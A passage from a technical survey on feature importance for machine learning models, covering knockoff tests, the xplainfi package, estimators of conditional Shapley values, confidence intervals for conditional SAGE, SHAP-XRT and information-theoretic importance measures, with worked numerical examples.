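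The same symmetry makes it possible to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant features among those selected. Each feature gets a statistic $W_j$, which is large and positive if the replacement made with the target predicts better. For an irrelevant feature, the sign of $W_j$ is a coin flip. The number of features below $-t$ therefore indicates how many irrelevant ones lie above $t$. For a target rate $q$, the procedure selects every feature at or above the smallest $t$ for which

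$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q.$$

With ten features above $t$ and one below $-t$, the ratio is $2/10$, which meets a target rate of 20%. The knockoff test of Watson and Wright cannot use this rule, because swapping one feature with its knockoff can change the statistics of the others.

Both guarantees hold for any number of rows and any model, but only if the analyst knows two true averages of $X_j$, one given the other features and one given the other features and the target. In practice, the analyst has to estimate both by regression. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that adding an irrelevant input changes a regularised regression by an amount that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so the two replacements become alike as the data grow. They conjecture that this is enough to preserve the guarantees.

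The method can also miss relevant features because it uses only averages. If $Y = X_1^2$ and $X_1$ is independent of the other features and symmetric around zero, knowing $Y$ does not change the average of $X_1$. Both replacements then have the same distribution, so the test has no power, even though $X_1$ determines $Y$.

In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, semi-knockoffs were clearly more powerful than the holdout randomization test, which uses conditional draws but needs separate test rows. The corrected tests for CFI and LOCO made few discoveries. The distilled conditional randomization test also had low power in one simulation, where the only relevant feature had an irrelevant near-copy. This test first predicts the target from all the other features and then checks whether $X_j$ explains what remains, so the near-copy had already accounted for most of the signal. Repeating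 the shuffles five times made semi-knockoffs the most powerful method in that simulation.

### Tests and intervals in the xplainfi package

The R package xplainfi, from Burk and colleagues, implements permutation importance, CFI, LOCO and both versions of SAGE. It also offers LOCO for groups of features and relative feature importance, which conditions on a chosen subset of the other features. Analysts can choose among four samplers, based on normal distributions, adversarial random forests, conditional inference trees and knockoffs. Conditional inference trees use statistical tests to choose their splits and can handle mixed data. Knockoffs work only with CFI, while the other three also work with relative feature importance and conditional SAGE.

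The package's documentation uses a simulated dataset of 5,000 rows in which the target is $2X_1 + X_3$ plus a little noise. $X_2$ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.8 with $X_1$, and $X_4$ is irrelevant and independent. Burk and colleagues report these results for random forests:

| Feature | Permutation importance | CFI with knockoffs | p-value for CFI | LOCO | p-value for LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
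| $X_1$ | 6.67 | 3.06 | below 0.001 | 0.75 | below 0.001 |
| $X_2$ | 0.152 | 0.0036 | 0.11 | 0.0023 | 0.00000002 |
| $X_3$ | 1.82 | 1.87 | below 0.001 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |
| $X_4$ | 0.00002 | 0.00015 | 0.40 | 0.0041 | below 0.001 |

The CFI test gives the right answer for all four features. The LOCO test, a Wilcoxon test proposed by Lei and colleagues, gives overwhelming evidence that $X_2$ and $X_4$ matter, although neither does. A forest grows differently with three columns than with four, and there are probably enough test rows for the test to detect that difference. All four LOCO scores also lie below their confidence intervals, probably because the score and the interval summarise the differences between rows in different ways. For $X_1$, for example, the score is 0.75 and the interval runs from 1.05 to 1.29.

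For scores from repeated splits of the data, the package offers the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which widens intervals to account for overlap between the training sets. Burk and colleagues recommend about 15 splits and warn that the correction improves coverage but leaves it imperfect. They consider its use with methods other than permutation importance experimental. The correction does not change what the score measures. In another run of the example, with boosted trees, the irrelevant $X_2$ had a positive permutation importance with a corrected p-value of 0.004.

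Burk and colleagues decline to offer confidence intervals for SAGE. Covert and colleagues built intervals from the variation between sampled feature orders, but nobody knows how often these contain the true value. xplainfi uses this variation only to decide when to stop sampling. It can also print uncorrected intervals for scores from repeated splits, but Burk and colleagues include these only for comparison and describe them as not valid for inference.

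## Conditional expectations for subsets of features in Shapley values

CFI needs one conditional distribution per feature. A conditional Shapley value needs the expected prediction

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

for every coalition $S$. The empty coalition and the full one are easy, because their values are the average prediction and the actual prediction. That leaves $2^d - 2$ coalitions for $d$ features, so ten features need 1,022 conditional distributions instead of ten. Most of these are also harder to estimate. If only the number of rooms is known, the sampler has to draw floor area, age and location together, and the drawn values must fit one another as well as the number of rooms.

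Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, divide the estimators into two families. Monte Carlo methods draw $K$ sets of values for the unknown features, $x_{-S}^{(k)}$, and average the model's predictions:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_{-S}^{(k)}, x_S\big).$$

Regression methods skip the sampling and learn the average prediction directly.

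### Normal distributions and copulas

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, kept KernelSHAP's way of combining the coalition values but replaced its marginal draws with conditional ones. Their simplest estimator treats the features as jointly normal and extends the earlier formula for one unknown feature to several. Given the features in $S$, the others are jointly normal with mean and covariance

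$$\mu_{-S} + \Sigma_{-S,S}\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S), \qquad \Sigma_{-S,-S} - \Sigma_{-S,S}\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\Sigma_{S,-S}.$$

One set of averages $\mu$ and covariances $\Sigma$, calculated once from the training rows, serves every coalition.

Suppose houses have on average 4 rooms and 100 square metres of floor area, with standard deviations of 2 and 50 and a correlation of 0.9. The covariance is then $0.9 \times 2 \times 50 = 90$. For a five-room house, floor area has mean $100 + \frac{90}{4}(5 - 4) = 122.5$ and variance $2500 - \frac{90^2}{4} = 475$, so its standard deviation is about 22.

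The conditional mean is enough for a linear model, but other models can also require the conditional variance. Let $f(x) = x_1^2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The prediction at the point (2, 2) is 4, and the average prediction is 1. Given $X_2 = 2$, $X_1$ has mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, so the expected prediction is $1.8^2 + 0.19 = 3.43$. $X_1$ adds 3 to the expected prediction if it is added first and 0.57 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.785. $X_2$ adds 2.43 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is 1.215.

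The normal assumption can fail badly for real measurements. For a one-room house, the formulas above give a mean area of 32.5 square metres and a standard deviation of 22, so about 7% of the draws are negative. The second estimator of Aas and colleagues avoids this with a Gaussian copula. A copula describes how features depend on one another, separately from how each one varies by itself. The procedure has three steps:

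1. Convert each value to its percentile among the training rows, and each percentile to the matching point on a standard normal curve.
2. Use the normal formulas to draw the unknown features on this converted scale.
3. Convert the draws back to the values at the same percentiles in the training data.

If one-room houses lie at the 7th percentile for rooms, their converted value is −1.5. With a correlation of 0.9 on the converted scale, their converted area is normal with mean −1.35 and standard deviation 0.44. A draw of −1.5 is then converted back to the 7th percentile of the areas in the data, which cannot be negative because no area in the data is.

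Aas and colleagues tested these estimators on simulated data with known Shapley values, using 2,000 training rows. With three normally distributed features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but every conditional estimator was more accurate once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The normal estimator was generally the best, as expected with normal features.

### Weighting similar rows

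A third estimator makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It gives each training row a weight that depends on how close its known features are to those of the row under study. For training row $x^i$, the distance and the weight are

$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{(x_S - x_S^i)^\top \Sigma_{S,S}^{-1} (x_S - x_S^i)}{|S|}}, \qquad w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{D_i^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

and the estimate is a weighted average of predictions:

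$$\hat v(S) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, f(x_{-S}^i, x_S)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The table applies this with bandwidth $\sigma = 0.5$ to the four houses from the first section, when we know only that a house has one room.

| House | Rooms | Floor area (m²) | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 35 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 70 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| C | 5 | 120 | 1.34 | 0.03 |
| D | 8 | 210 | 2.34 | 0.00 |

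The weighted average area is 47 square metres, against 109 without weights. With $\sigma = 0.1$, only house A counts and the average is 35. A small bandwidth gives noisy estimates because they rest on few rows, while a large one includes rows that do not resemble the house. As $\sigma$ grows, the method approaches KernelSHAP. Ideally, an analyst would use a statistical criterion to choose a separate bandwidth for each coalition and each prediction. This takes so much computation that Aas and colleagues also tried one bandwidth for all coalitions of the same size, and a fixed value of 0.1.

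Weighting works well when a coalition has few features, but with many known features, hardly any training row is close on all of them. Aas and colleagues therefore weighted rows only for coalitions of up to three features and used the normal or copula formulas for larger ones. With ten features in total, weighting then covers 175 of the 1,022 coalitions.

### Vine copulas

A Gaussian copula can't describe features that take extreme values together. In *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues (2021) replace it with a vine copula, which builds the joint distribution from two-variable pieces of any shape. For three features, the density is

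$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3) = p_1(x_1)\,p_2(x_2)\,p_3(x_3)\cdot c_{12}\cdot c_{23}\cdot c_{13|2}.$$

The $p$ factors describe each feature by itself. The pair copulas $c_{12}$ and $c_{23}$ link neighbouring features, and $c_{13|2}$ describes the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_3$ that remains once $X_2$ is known. With ten features, there are 45 pair copulas. To keep the fit manageable, the method assumes that the form of $c_{13|2}$ is the same for every value of $X_2$.

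One way to use the fitted vine is to draw the unknown features from it. Another, called the ratio method, keeps the weighted average of the previous estimator and changes the weights to

$$w_i = \frac{\hat c(u_{-S}^i, u_S)}{\hat c(u_{-S}^i)},$$

where $u$ stands for the features converted to percentiles. The weight is large if row $i$'s values for the unknown features are much more common alongside the known values than they are in general.

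The order of the features in a vine limits which coalitions it can handle easily. A vine in the order 1–2–3–4 can readily simulate features 3 and 4 given 1 and 2, but simulating 2 and 3 given 1 and 4 requires computationally intensive numerical integration. The method therefore fits vines in different orders, found by random search, until at least one of them can handle each coalition easily. This takes about $2^{d-2}$ vines for simulation and $2^{d-3}$ for the ratio method, or 256 and 128 for ten features.

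In simulations, Aas, Nagler and colleagues explained random forests trained on ten skewed, dependent features. With 10,000 training rows, the ratio method's error was about 20% of the best earlier estimator's under strong dependence and about half under weak dependence. With 100 rows and weak dependence, some simpler estimators were more accurate. The simulated features followed a distribution that a vine can represent, which favours the method. The ratio method took about ten times as long as the Gaussian copula, and simulation from the vine took up to 100 times as long.

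In data on abalone, a sea snail, all pairs of size and weight measurements have correlations above 0.775, and the measurements are especially tightly linked among the smallest animals. The Gaussian copula does not capture this tighter link. For a small shell weight, it produced lengths far outside the observed range, while the ratio method's lengths stayed within it.

### Counting the rows in a tree's leaves

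When the model is a decision tree, the calculation is simpler. The tree predicts a constant $f_m$ in each leaf $L_m$, so the expected prediction depends only on the probability of landing in each leaf given the known features. Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021), in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations*, estimate it by counting:

$$\hat v(S) = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{m} f_m\,\frac{N(L_m)}{N(L_m^S)}.$$

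The sum covers the leaves compatible with the known values. $N(L_m)$ is the number of training rows in leaf $L_m$, $N(L_m^S)$ is the number that meet the leaf's conditions on the known features, and $Z$ rescales the fractions so that they sum to 1.

For example, take a tree trained on 100 houses that first splits on floor area and then, for small houses, on rooms:

| Leaf | Houses | Predicted price |
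|---|---|---|
| Under 100 m², up to 4 rooms | 45 | $200,000 |
| Under 100 m², more than 4 rooms | 5 | $250,000 |
| 100 m² or more | 50 | $500,000 |

Suppose that 40 of the 50 large houses have more than four rooms, and that we know only that a house has six rooms. The average prediction for the 45 houses with more than four rooms is about $472,000. The counting formula assigns a fraction of 5/45 to the small-house leaf and 50/100 to the large-house leaf, which gives an estimate of about $455,000 after rescaling. The usual tree algorithm in the SHAP library works down from the top of the tree and, at a split on an unknown feature, follows both branches, weighted by their shares of the training rows. Its estimate is $375,000, because the tree splits on area before it uses the number of rooms, so each branch gets a weight of one half.

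Amoukou and colleagues compared the estimators on a tree trained on 10,000 rows with three normally distributed features, for which they could calculate the true expectations. The counting estimate was close to the true values, and the SHAP library's estimate was far from them.

They also found a problem with how analysts treat categorical features. Software often splits a feature such as education into several yes/no columns, and analysts then add up the columns' Shapley values. This sum generally differs from the Shapley value of education itself, which is computed by adding all its columns to each coalition together. On US census data, summing the columns' values changed the ranking of the features in 10% of cases.

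### Generative models and learned value functions

Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained neural networks to handle every coalition at once. One of their methods uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each row into a few hidden numbers, $z$, and learns to rebuild the row from them. An extra network, the masked encoder, learns to infer $z$ from the known features alone. To sample the unknown features, the method draws $z$ from the masked encoder, $r(z \mid x_S)$, and then draws a full row from the decoder, $p(x' \mid z)$:

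$$\hat p(x' \mid x_S) = \int p(x' \mid z)\, r(z \mid x_S)\, dz.$$

The other method is a regression. Since the conditional average minimises squared error, a network trained to predict $f(X)$ from $X_S$ under that loss learns $v(S)$. Training takes the rows one at a time, picks a random coalition, replaces the other features with a value that never occurs in the data, and adjusts the network's output towards the prediction $f(x)$ for the complete row. The loss of this surrogate network $g$ is

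$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(X) - g(X_S)\big)^2\right],$$

averaged over rows and over coalitions drawn with their Shapley weights.

The same loss measures the accuracy of any estimator of $v(S)$, even when the true values are unknown. It cannot reach zero, because the known features do not fully determine the prediction. Frye and colleagues report these errors:

| Dataset | Marginal draws | Autoencoder | Surrogate |
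|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The drug data have only ten yes/no features, so conditional averages can be computed from rows that match exactly. These averages have an error of 0.0436, which is approximately the lowest possible. The error is about 0.020 higher with marginal draws, 0.010 higher with the autoencoder and 0.0005 higher with the surrogate.

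The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision. But the surrogate must be retrained for every model it explains, while a model of the features can be reused. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) suggests that researchers could fit one good generative model to a popular dataset and share it with anyone who trains a predictor on those data.

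### Using a tabular foundation model

A separate regression for each coalition can be more accurate than one surrogate, but it requires thousands of training runs. Olsen and Christensen (2026) avoid this training in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* by using TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic tables. TabPFN takes labelled and unlabelled rows as a single input and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights.

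To estimate the value $v(S)$ of a coalition $S$, the method gives TabPFN the training rows with only the columns in $S$, and uses the predictions of the model under study as labels. If $S$ contains only the number of rooms, the table has a column of room counts and a column of predicted prices. TabPFN's prediction for a five-room house is the estimate of $v(S)$ for that house.

Olsen and Christensen also tried handling many coalitions with one table:

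- **Direct:** give TabPFN the complete table and mark the unknown features as missing only in the rows to predict.
- **Augmented:** include rows with missing values in the table as well, covering every coalition, up to 50,000 rows in total.
- **Augmented by size:** use a separate table for each coalition size.

With eight features, the augmented table leaves 196 rows per coalition, but with 14 it leaves only three. The direct version performed poorly, probably because the pretraining tables rarely had whole columns missing. Using separate tables gave the most accurate results.

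In a simulation with eight normal features and a smooth model with interactions, TabPFN was the best regression method, but estimators that assumed normal features were more accurate because the assumption was true. Averaging eight passes through the network instead of using one hardly improved the results and raised total time from 64 to 210 seconds.

On real data, Olsen and Christensen used the error measure of Frye and colleagues, weighting each coalition equally. The table compares TabPFN version 2.5, pretrained partly on real data and averaged over eight passes, with a strong competitor on each dataset.

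| Dataset (features) | Model explained | Marginal draws | Competitor | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, numbers only (7) | Smooth regression | 8.679 | 1.169, regression of the same type, 2 minutes | 1.136, 2 minutes |
| Abalone (8) | Smooth regression | 9.144 | 1.180, autoencoder, 12 hours | 1.142, 4 minutes |
| Diabetes (10) | Linear | 0.196 | 0.126, linear regression, 2 seconds | 0.125, 14 minutes |
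| Wine (11) | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071, random forest, 9 hours | 0.129, 29 minutes |
| Adult income (14) | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026, boosted trees, 35 days | 0.029, 3 days |

The times are only roughly comparable, because TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the other methods on ordinary processors. With one pass instead of eight, TabPFN took 11 hours on the income data and had the same error of 0.029.

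Olsen and Christensen describe TabPFN as slightly worse than tree-based regressions on the last two datasets. This understates the gap on the wine data, where TabPFN's error is much closer to the error of marginal draws than to the random forest's. A forest's predictions change in jumps, which TabPFN's smooth predictions approximate poorly. On the diabetes data, a linear regression does almost as well in two seconds because the model being explained is linear. Both results fit the advice of Olsen and colleagues to choose a regression that resembles the model being explained.

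### Images and text

An image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so most methods group the pixels into regions and replace the missing regions with something simple. *Seeing Through Distractions* (2026) uses a fixed baseline. For text, *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) replaces each missing word with a mask symbol, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) removes parts of the input by blocking the model's attention to them. These methods all take little compute, but they produce inputs unlike ordinary pictures and sentences, which is also the objection to marginal draws.

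A generative model can fill in the missing features with plausible content instead. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to repaint the regions that an explanation ranks as most important, and checks whether the classifier's prediction changes. Stable Diffusion handles scattered single pixels badly, so the method repaints square patches 16 pixels wide. It stops at half the image, because beyond that the generator often adds another object. This limit matters for Shapley values, which give the same total weight to each coalition size and so need many images with most of their pixels missing. The repainted regions are also not samples conditioned only on the rest of the image, because a prompt steers them towards the class that the classifier ranks second.

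*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) reduces the number of coalitions by treating the whole image as one player and the whole text as the other. Only two coalitions then need generated content: the image without its text, and the text without its image. The method uses diffusion models for both. An image diffusion model adds noise to a picture and reconstructs a plausible version, while a text diffusion model masks words and predicts replacements. The combined effect splits into three parts: what the image adds alone, what the text adds alone, and an interaction,

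$$\Phi_{IT} = v(\text{both}) - v(\text{image}) - v(\text{text}) + v(\varnothing).$$

The Shapley value splits the interaction equally between the two players, as it did with the overlap between area and rooms in the house example.

### Confidence intervals for conditional SAGE

Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, proposes confidence intervals for conditional SAGE, which Burk and colleagues left out of their package. Gnasso measures how well a coalition's expected prediction reproduces the model's own prediction, instead of the target:

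$$V(S) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\big(f(X) - v(S; X)\big)^2\right].$$

For the best possible predictor under squared error, this gives the same scores as ordinary conditional SAGE.

The estimator first corrects a bias. Averaging $B$ conditional draws gives a noisy value for $v(S;x)$, and squaring the difference turns that noise into a positive error of the conditional variance divided by $B$. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $f(x) = x_1$, suppose that only $X_2$ is known at the point (1, 1). The true squared difference is $(1 - 0.9)^2 = 0.01$, but with 20 draws the estimate averages $0.01 + 0.19/20 = 0.0195$. Gnasso splits the draws into two halves with separate averages, $\hat v_a$ and $\hat v_b$, and uses the product

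$$\big(f(x) - \hat v_a\big)\big(f(x) - \hat v_b\big).$$

The errors of the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average.

The full procedure divides the rows into three groups. For each group, it fits a Gaussian copula to the other two and calculates each feature's contribution in every row, averaged over 30 random feature orders. The score is the mean over all $n$ rows, and the 95% interval is

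$$\hat\Psi_j \pm 1.96\,\frac{\mathrm{sd}_j}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}_j$ is the standard deviation of the contributions between rows.

The proof that this interval is valid in large samples rests on four assumptions:

- The features are continuous, with a density that stays above some positive level on a bounded region.
- The trained model approaches its ideal version faster than $n^{-1/4}$.
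- The estimated copula approaches the true one at that rate too.
- The contributions vary between rows.

Gnasso's simulations use normal features, which are unbounded and so violate the first assumption. Gnasso assumes a convergence rate for the copula estimator but does not prove that any estimator achieves it. The last assumption fails for a feature that adds nothing to any coalition, although in a simulation the test rejected the null hypothesis for such a feature 5% of the time.

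With 500 rows and independent features, the 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of simulations. Correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ lowered the coverage:

| Correlation | Coverage for $X_1$ | Coverage for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

In a separate run at a correlation of 0.9, coverage for $X_1$ fell from 0.76 with 500 rows to 0.46 with 2,000. The scores were right on average, but their spread between simulations stayed near 0.46 while the estimated standard error shrank with more rows. Gnasso attributes this to nearly degenerate conditional distributions, and recommends scoring highly correlated features as a group or estimating the standard error by resampling.

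The small number of feature orders is a more likely cause. Gnasso's formula uses the same sampled orders for every row. In this simulation, where the model is $2x_1 + x_2 + x_3$, $X_1$ adds 8.41 if it joins before $X_2$ and 0.76 if it joins after. Among 30 random orders, the share in which $X_1$ comes before $X_2$ has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, which moves the score by about 0.7, or by 0.4 if each of the three groups has its own orders. Adding rows does not reduce this error, and the standard error does not include it. If this explanation is right, sampling more orders would fix the intervals. Gnasso's tests of the number of orders could not reveal the problem because they used independent features, for which the order makes no difference in a linear model.

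The intervals also depend on the copula. Their coverage fell to 0.80 and 0.88 when a Gaussian copula could not represent the dependence between $X_1$ and $X_2$.

Like any positive SAGE value, a significant score does not show that a feature is needed. In another simulation, the model ignored $X_2$, which had a correlation of 0.8 with a feature the model used, yet the method found $X_2$ significant in all 60 runs. On concrete-strength data, all eight features were significant, as one would expect of correlated features.

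### SHAP-XRT

Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues (2022), in *SHAP-XRT*, connect each term of a local Shapley value to a test of conditional independence. The test concerns one row, one feature $X_j$ and one coalition $S$, and the model's output must lie between 0 and 1, like a probability. Its null hypothesis is that fixing $X_j$ at its actual value does not change the distribution of the output when the features in $S$ are already fixed. The procedure is as follows:

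1. Fix the features in $S$ and $X_j$ at their actual values, draw the others from their conditional distribution, and record the output, $t$.
2. Fix only the features in $S$, draw all the others, including $X_j$, and record the output. Repeat this $K$ times.
3. Count the outputs from step 2 that are at least as large as $t$, add 1, and divide by $K + 1$.

If $t$ is 0.8 and four of 99 outputs reach 0.8, the p-value is $5/100 = 0.05$. The test is one-sided, so it detects features that raise the output.

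Let $\gamma$ be the feature's surplus contribution to $S$. Teneggi and colleagues prove that the expected p-value is at most

$$1 - \frac{K}{K+1}\,\gamma,$$

and that for a negative $\gamma$ it is at least about $\gamma^2$ when $K$ is large. At the 5% level, a contribution above 0.95 therefore means that the test should reject, and one below −0.22 means that it should not. Any contribution in between leaves the result open.

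The Shapley value $\phi_j$ gives a similar bound for the hypothesis that the feature has no effect in any coalition. The p-value for this combined test is twice the Shapley-weighted average of the separate p-values, and its expected value is at most about $2(1 - \phi_j)$. In an example from the paper, a patient's weight has a Shapley value of 0.35, the largest of four. The bound is then 1.3, which is uninformative because a p-value cannot exceed 1. To guarantee an expected p-value below 0.05, the Shapley value would have to exceed 0.975, which means one feature would account for almost the whole range of the model's output.

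These bounds apply when each recorded output comes from a single draw. The test also allows each output to be an average over many draws, which makes it far more sensitive. In the limit, any positive contribution, however small, gives the smallest possible p-value, $1/(K+1)$. The p-value therefore depends on the number of draws as well as on the feature, and it does not measure effect size.

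## Conditional mutual information as a measure of importance

Importance scores based on prediction error depend on the model and the error measure. Information-theoretic scores instead measure how much a feature reduces uncertainty about the target. The two kinds of score are equal for the best possible predictor under log loss.

### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a variable measures how uncertain its value is:

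$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log p(y).$$

Logarithms to base 2 give the result in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats (1 bit is 0.693 nats). A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains once $X$ is known. Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

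Suppose half of the houses in a town are large, and 90% of the large houses and 10% of the small ones are expensive. Whether a house is expensive then has an entropy of 1 bit. Knowing its size reduces this to 0.469 bits, so size provides 0.531 bits of information about price.

Conditional mutual information is the further reduction in uncertainty from learning $X_j$ when the features in $S$ are already known:

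$$I(X_j;Y \mid X_S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_j).$$

Conditional mutual information is never negative, and it is zero exactly when $X_j$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $X_S$. *Null importance* (2026) calls a feature conditionally null if its conditional mutual information with the target, given all the other features, is zero. Recording a feature on another scale, such as the logarithm of floor area, does not change these quantities.

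The chain rule adds up the information of several features in any order:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y \mid X_1) = I(X_2;Y) + I(X_1;Y \mid X_2).$$

For jointly normal variables, each term is half the logarithm of a ratio of variances, $\tfrac12\ln\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_S, X_j)}$. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $Y = X_1 + \varepsilon$, the variance of $Y$ is 2 when neither feature is known, 1.19 when only $X_2$ is known, and 1 when $X_1$ is known. This gives:

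| Information in nats | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | $\tfrac12\ln(2/1) = 0.347$ | $\tfrac12\ln(2/1.19) = 0.260$ |
| Given the other feature | $\tfrac12\ln(1.19/1) = 0.087$ | 0 |

Both orders add up to 0.347, as the chain rule requires.

### Why surplus contributions are information

Log loss applies to models that predict a probability for each possible value of the target. The loss for one row is $-\ln f(y \mid x)$, where $y$ is the value that actually occurred. The best predictor that has only the features in $S$ outputs the true probabilities $p(y \mid x_S)$, and its average loss is

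$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(Y \mid X_S)\right] = H(Y \mid X_S).$$

The SAGE value function is the reduction in loss compared with knowing no features, so

$$v(S) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X_S) = I(X_S;Y),$$

$$v(S\cup\{j\}) - v(S) = H(Y \mid X_S) - H(Y \mid X_S, X_j) = I(X_j;Y \mid X_S).$$

As Covert and colleagues showed, a conditional SAGE value is therefore a weighted average of conditional mutual informations, one for each coalition $S$. In the example, $X_1$ scores $(0.347 + 0.087)/2 = 0.217$ nats and $X_2$ scores $(0.260 + 0)/2 = 0.130$. $X_1$ accounts for 63% of the total, compared with 59.5% under squared error.

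LOCO under log loss is $I(X_j;Y \mid X_{-j})$, the mutual information between a feature and the target given all the other features. It detects features that affect the target's spread but not its mean, which LOCO under squared error misses. A feature still scores zero if the other features include an exact copy of it.

The equivalence holds only for the best predictor with conditional draws. Any other model has an average log loss higher than $H(Y \mid X)$, so its scores also reflect its own errors. With marginal draws, averaging $p(y \mid x)$ over the unknown features no longer gives $p(y \mid x_S)$, and $X_2$ would score 0 in the example, as it does under squared error.

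### Redundancy and synergy

Conditioning on the other features can lower a feature's information or raise it. Co-information measures the net change:

$$C_j = I(X_j;Y) - I(X_j;Y \mid X_{-j}).$$

A positive value indicates redundancy, meaning that the other features already contain some of the information $X_j$ has about the target. In the example, the co-information is $0.347 - 0.087 = 0.260$ nats for $X_1$ and $0.260 - 0 = 0.260$ nats for $X_2$. The two values are always equal when there are only two features. Covered information disentanglement estimates this kind of shared information with a Markov random field and adds it back to a feature's score.

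A negative value means synergy, where features give more information about $Y$ together than separately. The earlier two-coin example is such a case. Let the coins be fair bits $X_1$ and $X_2$, and let $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Then $I(X_1;Y) = 0$ and $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2) = 1$ bit, so the co-information is $0 - 1 = -1$ bit.

The table shows four cases with fair bits. In the last one, $A$, $B$ and $C$ are independent fair bits, $X_1 = (A,B)$, $X_2 = (A,C)$, and the target is the pair $(A, B \text{ XOR } C)$.

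| Target | $I(X_1;Y)$ | $I(X_1;Y \mid X_2)$ | Co-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = X_1 = X_2$ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $Y = X_1 \text{ AND } X_2$ | 0.311 | 0.5 | −0.189 |
| $Y = X_1 \text{ XOR } X_2$ | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| $Y = (A,\ B \text{ XOR } C)$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows why a co-information of zero does not rule out redundancy or synergy. Both features contain $A$, and neither feature alone reveals $B \text{ XOR } C$, so 1 bit of redundancy cancels 1 bit of synergy.

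Conditional mutual information leaves out the redundant part of a feature's information but includes the synergistic part, and every feature in a synergy gets the full amount. Each input to an XOR scores 1 bit given the other, although the target contains only 1 bit in total. SAGE values avoid this double counting by giving each input half a bit.

### Partial information decomposition

Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed separating the parts that co-information mixes together. For two features, partial information decomposition splits their joint information about the target into four parts: redundant information, information unique to each feature, and synergistic information. The parts must satisfy three equations:

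$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{redundant},$$
$$I(X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant},$$
$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{unique}_1 + \text{unique}_2 + \text{redundant} + \text{synergistic}.$$

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so a researcher must also choose a definition of one part, usually redundancy. Van Santen, Rosseel and Marinazzo (2026), in *Between Hi-Fi and MMI*, compare the many definitions that researchers have proposed. If no part may be negative, redundancy must be at least the positive part of the co-information and at most the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For the AND example, three of the definitions give these results in bits:

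| Definition | Redundant | Unique to each | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi (smallest possible redundancy) | 0 | 0.311 | 0.189 |
| Dependency constraints | 0.082 | 0.229 | 0.271 |
| Minimum mutual information (largest possible) | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |

The mutual informations do not show whether the 0.311 bits each input carries are the same information, so Van Santen and colleagues consider both extremes defensible. But if one feature adds nothing once the other is known, every non-negative decomposition gives the same answer. The example with a correlation of 0.9 has 0.260 nats of redundant information and 0.087 nats unique to $X_1$, and the other terms are zero.

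*Reconsidering unique information* (Rauh et al., 2014) proves that no definition can satisfy Williams and Beer's axioms, have only non-negative parts, and also satisfy the identity property, which sets the redundancy of two features about the pair $(X_1,X_2)$ equal to their mutual information. In the counterexample, the third of three bits is the XOR of the other two, and the target contains all three. Each bit carries 1 bit of information about the target, but the target's entropy is only 2 bits, so some of the information must overlap. Yet any two of the bits are independent and determine the whole target, so the identity property requires the overlap between them to be zero.

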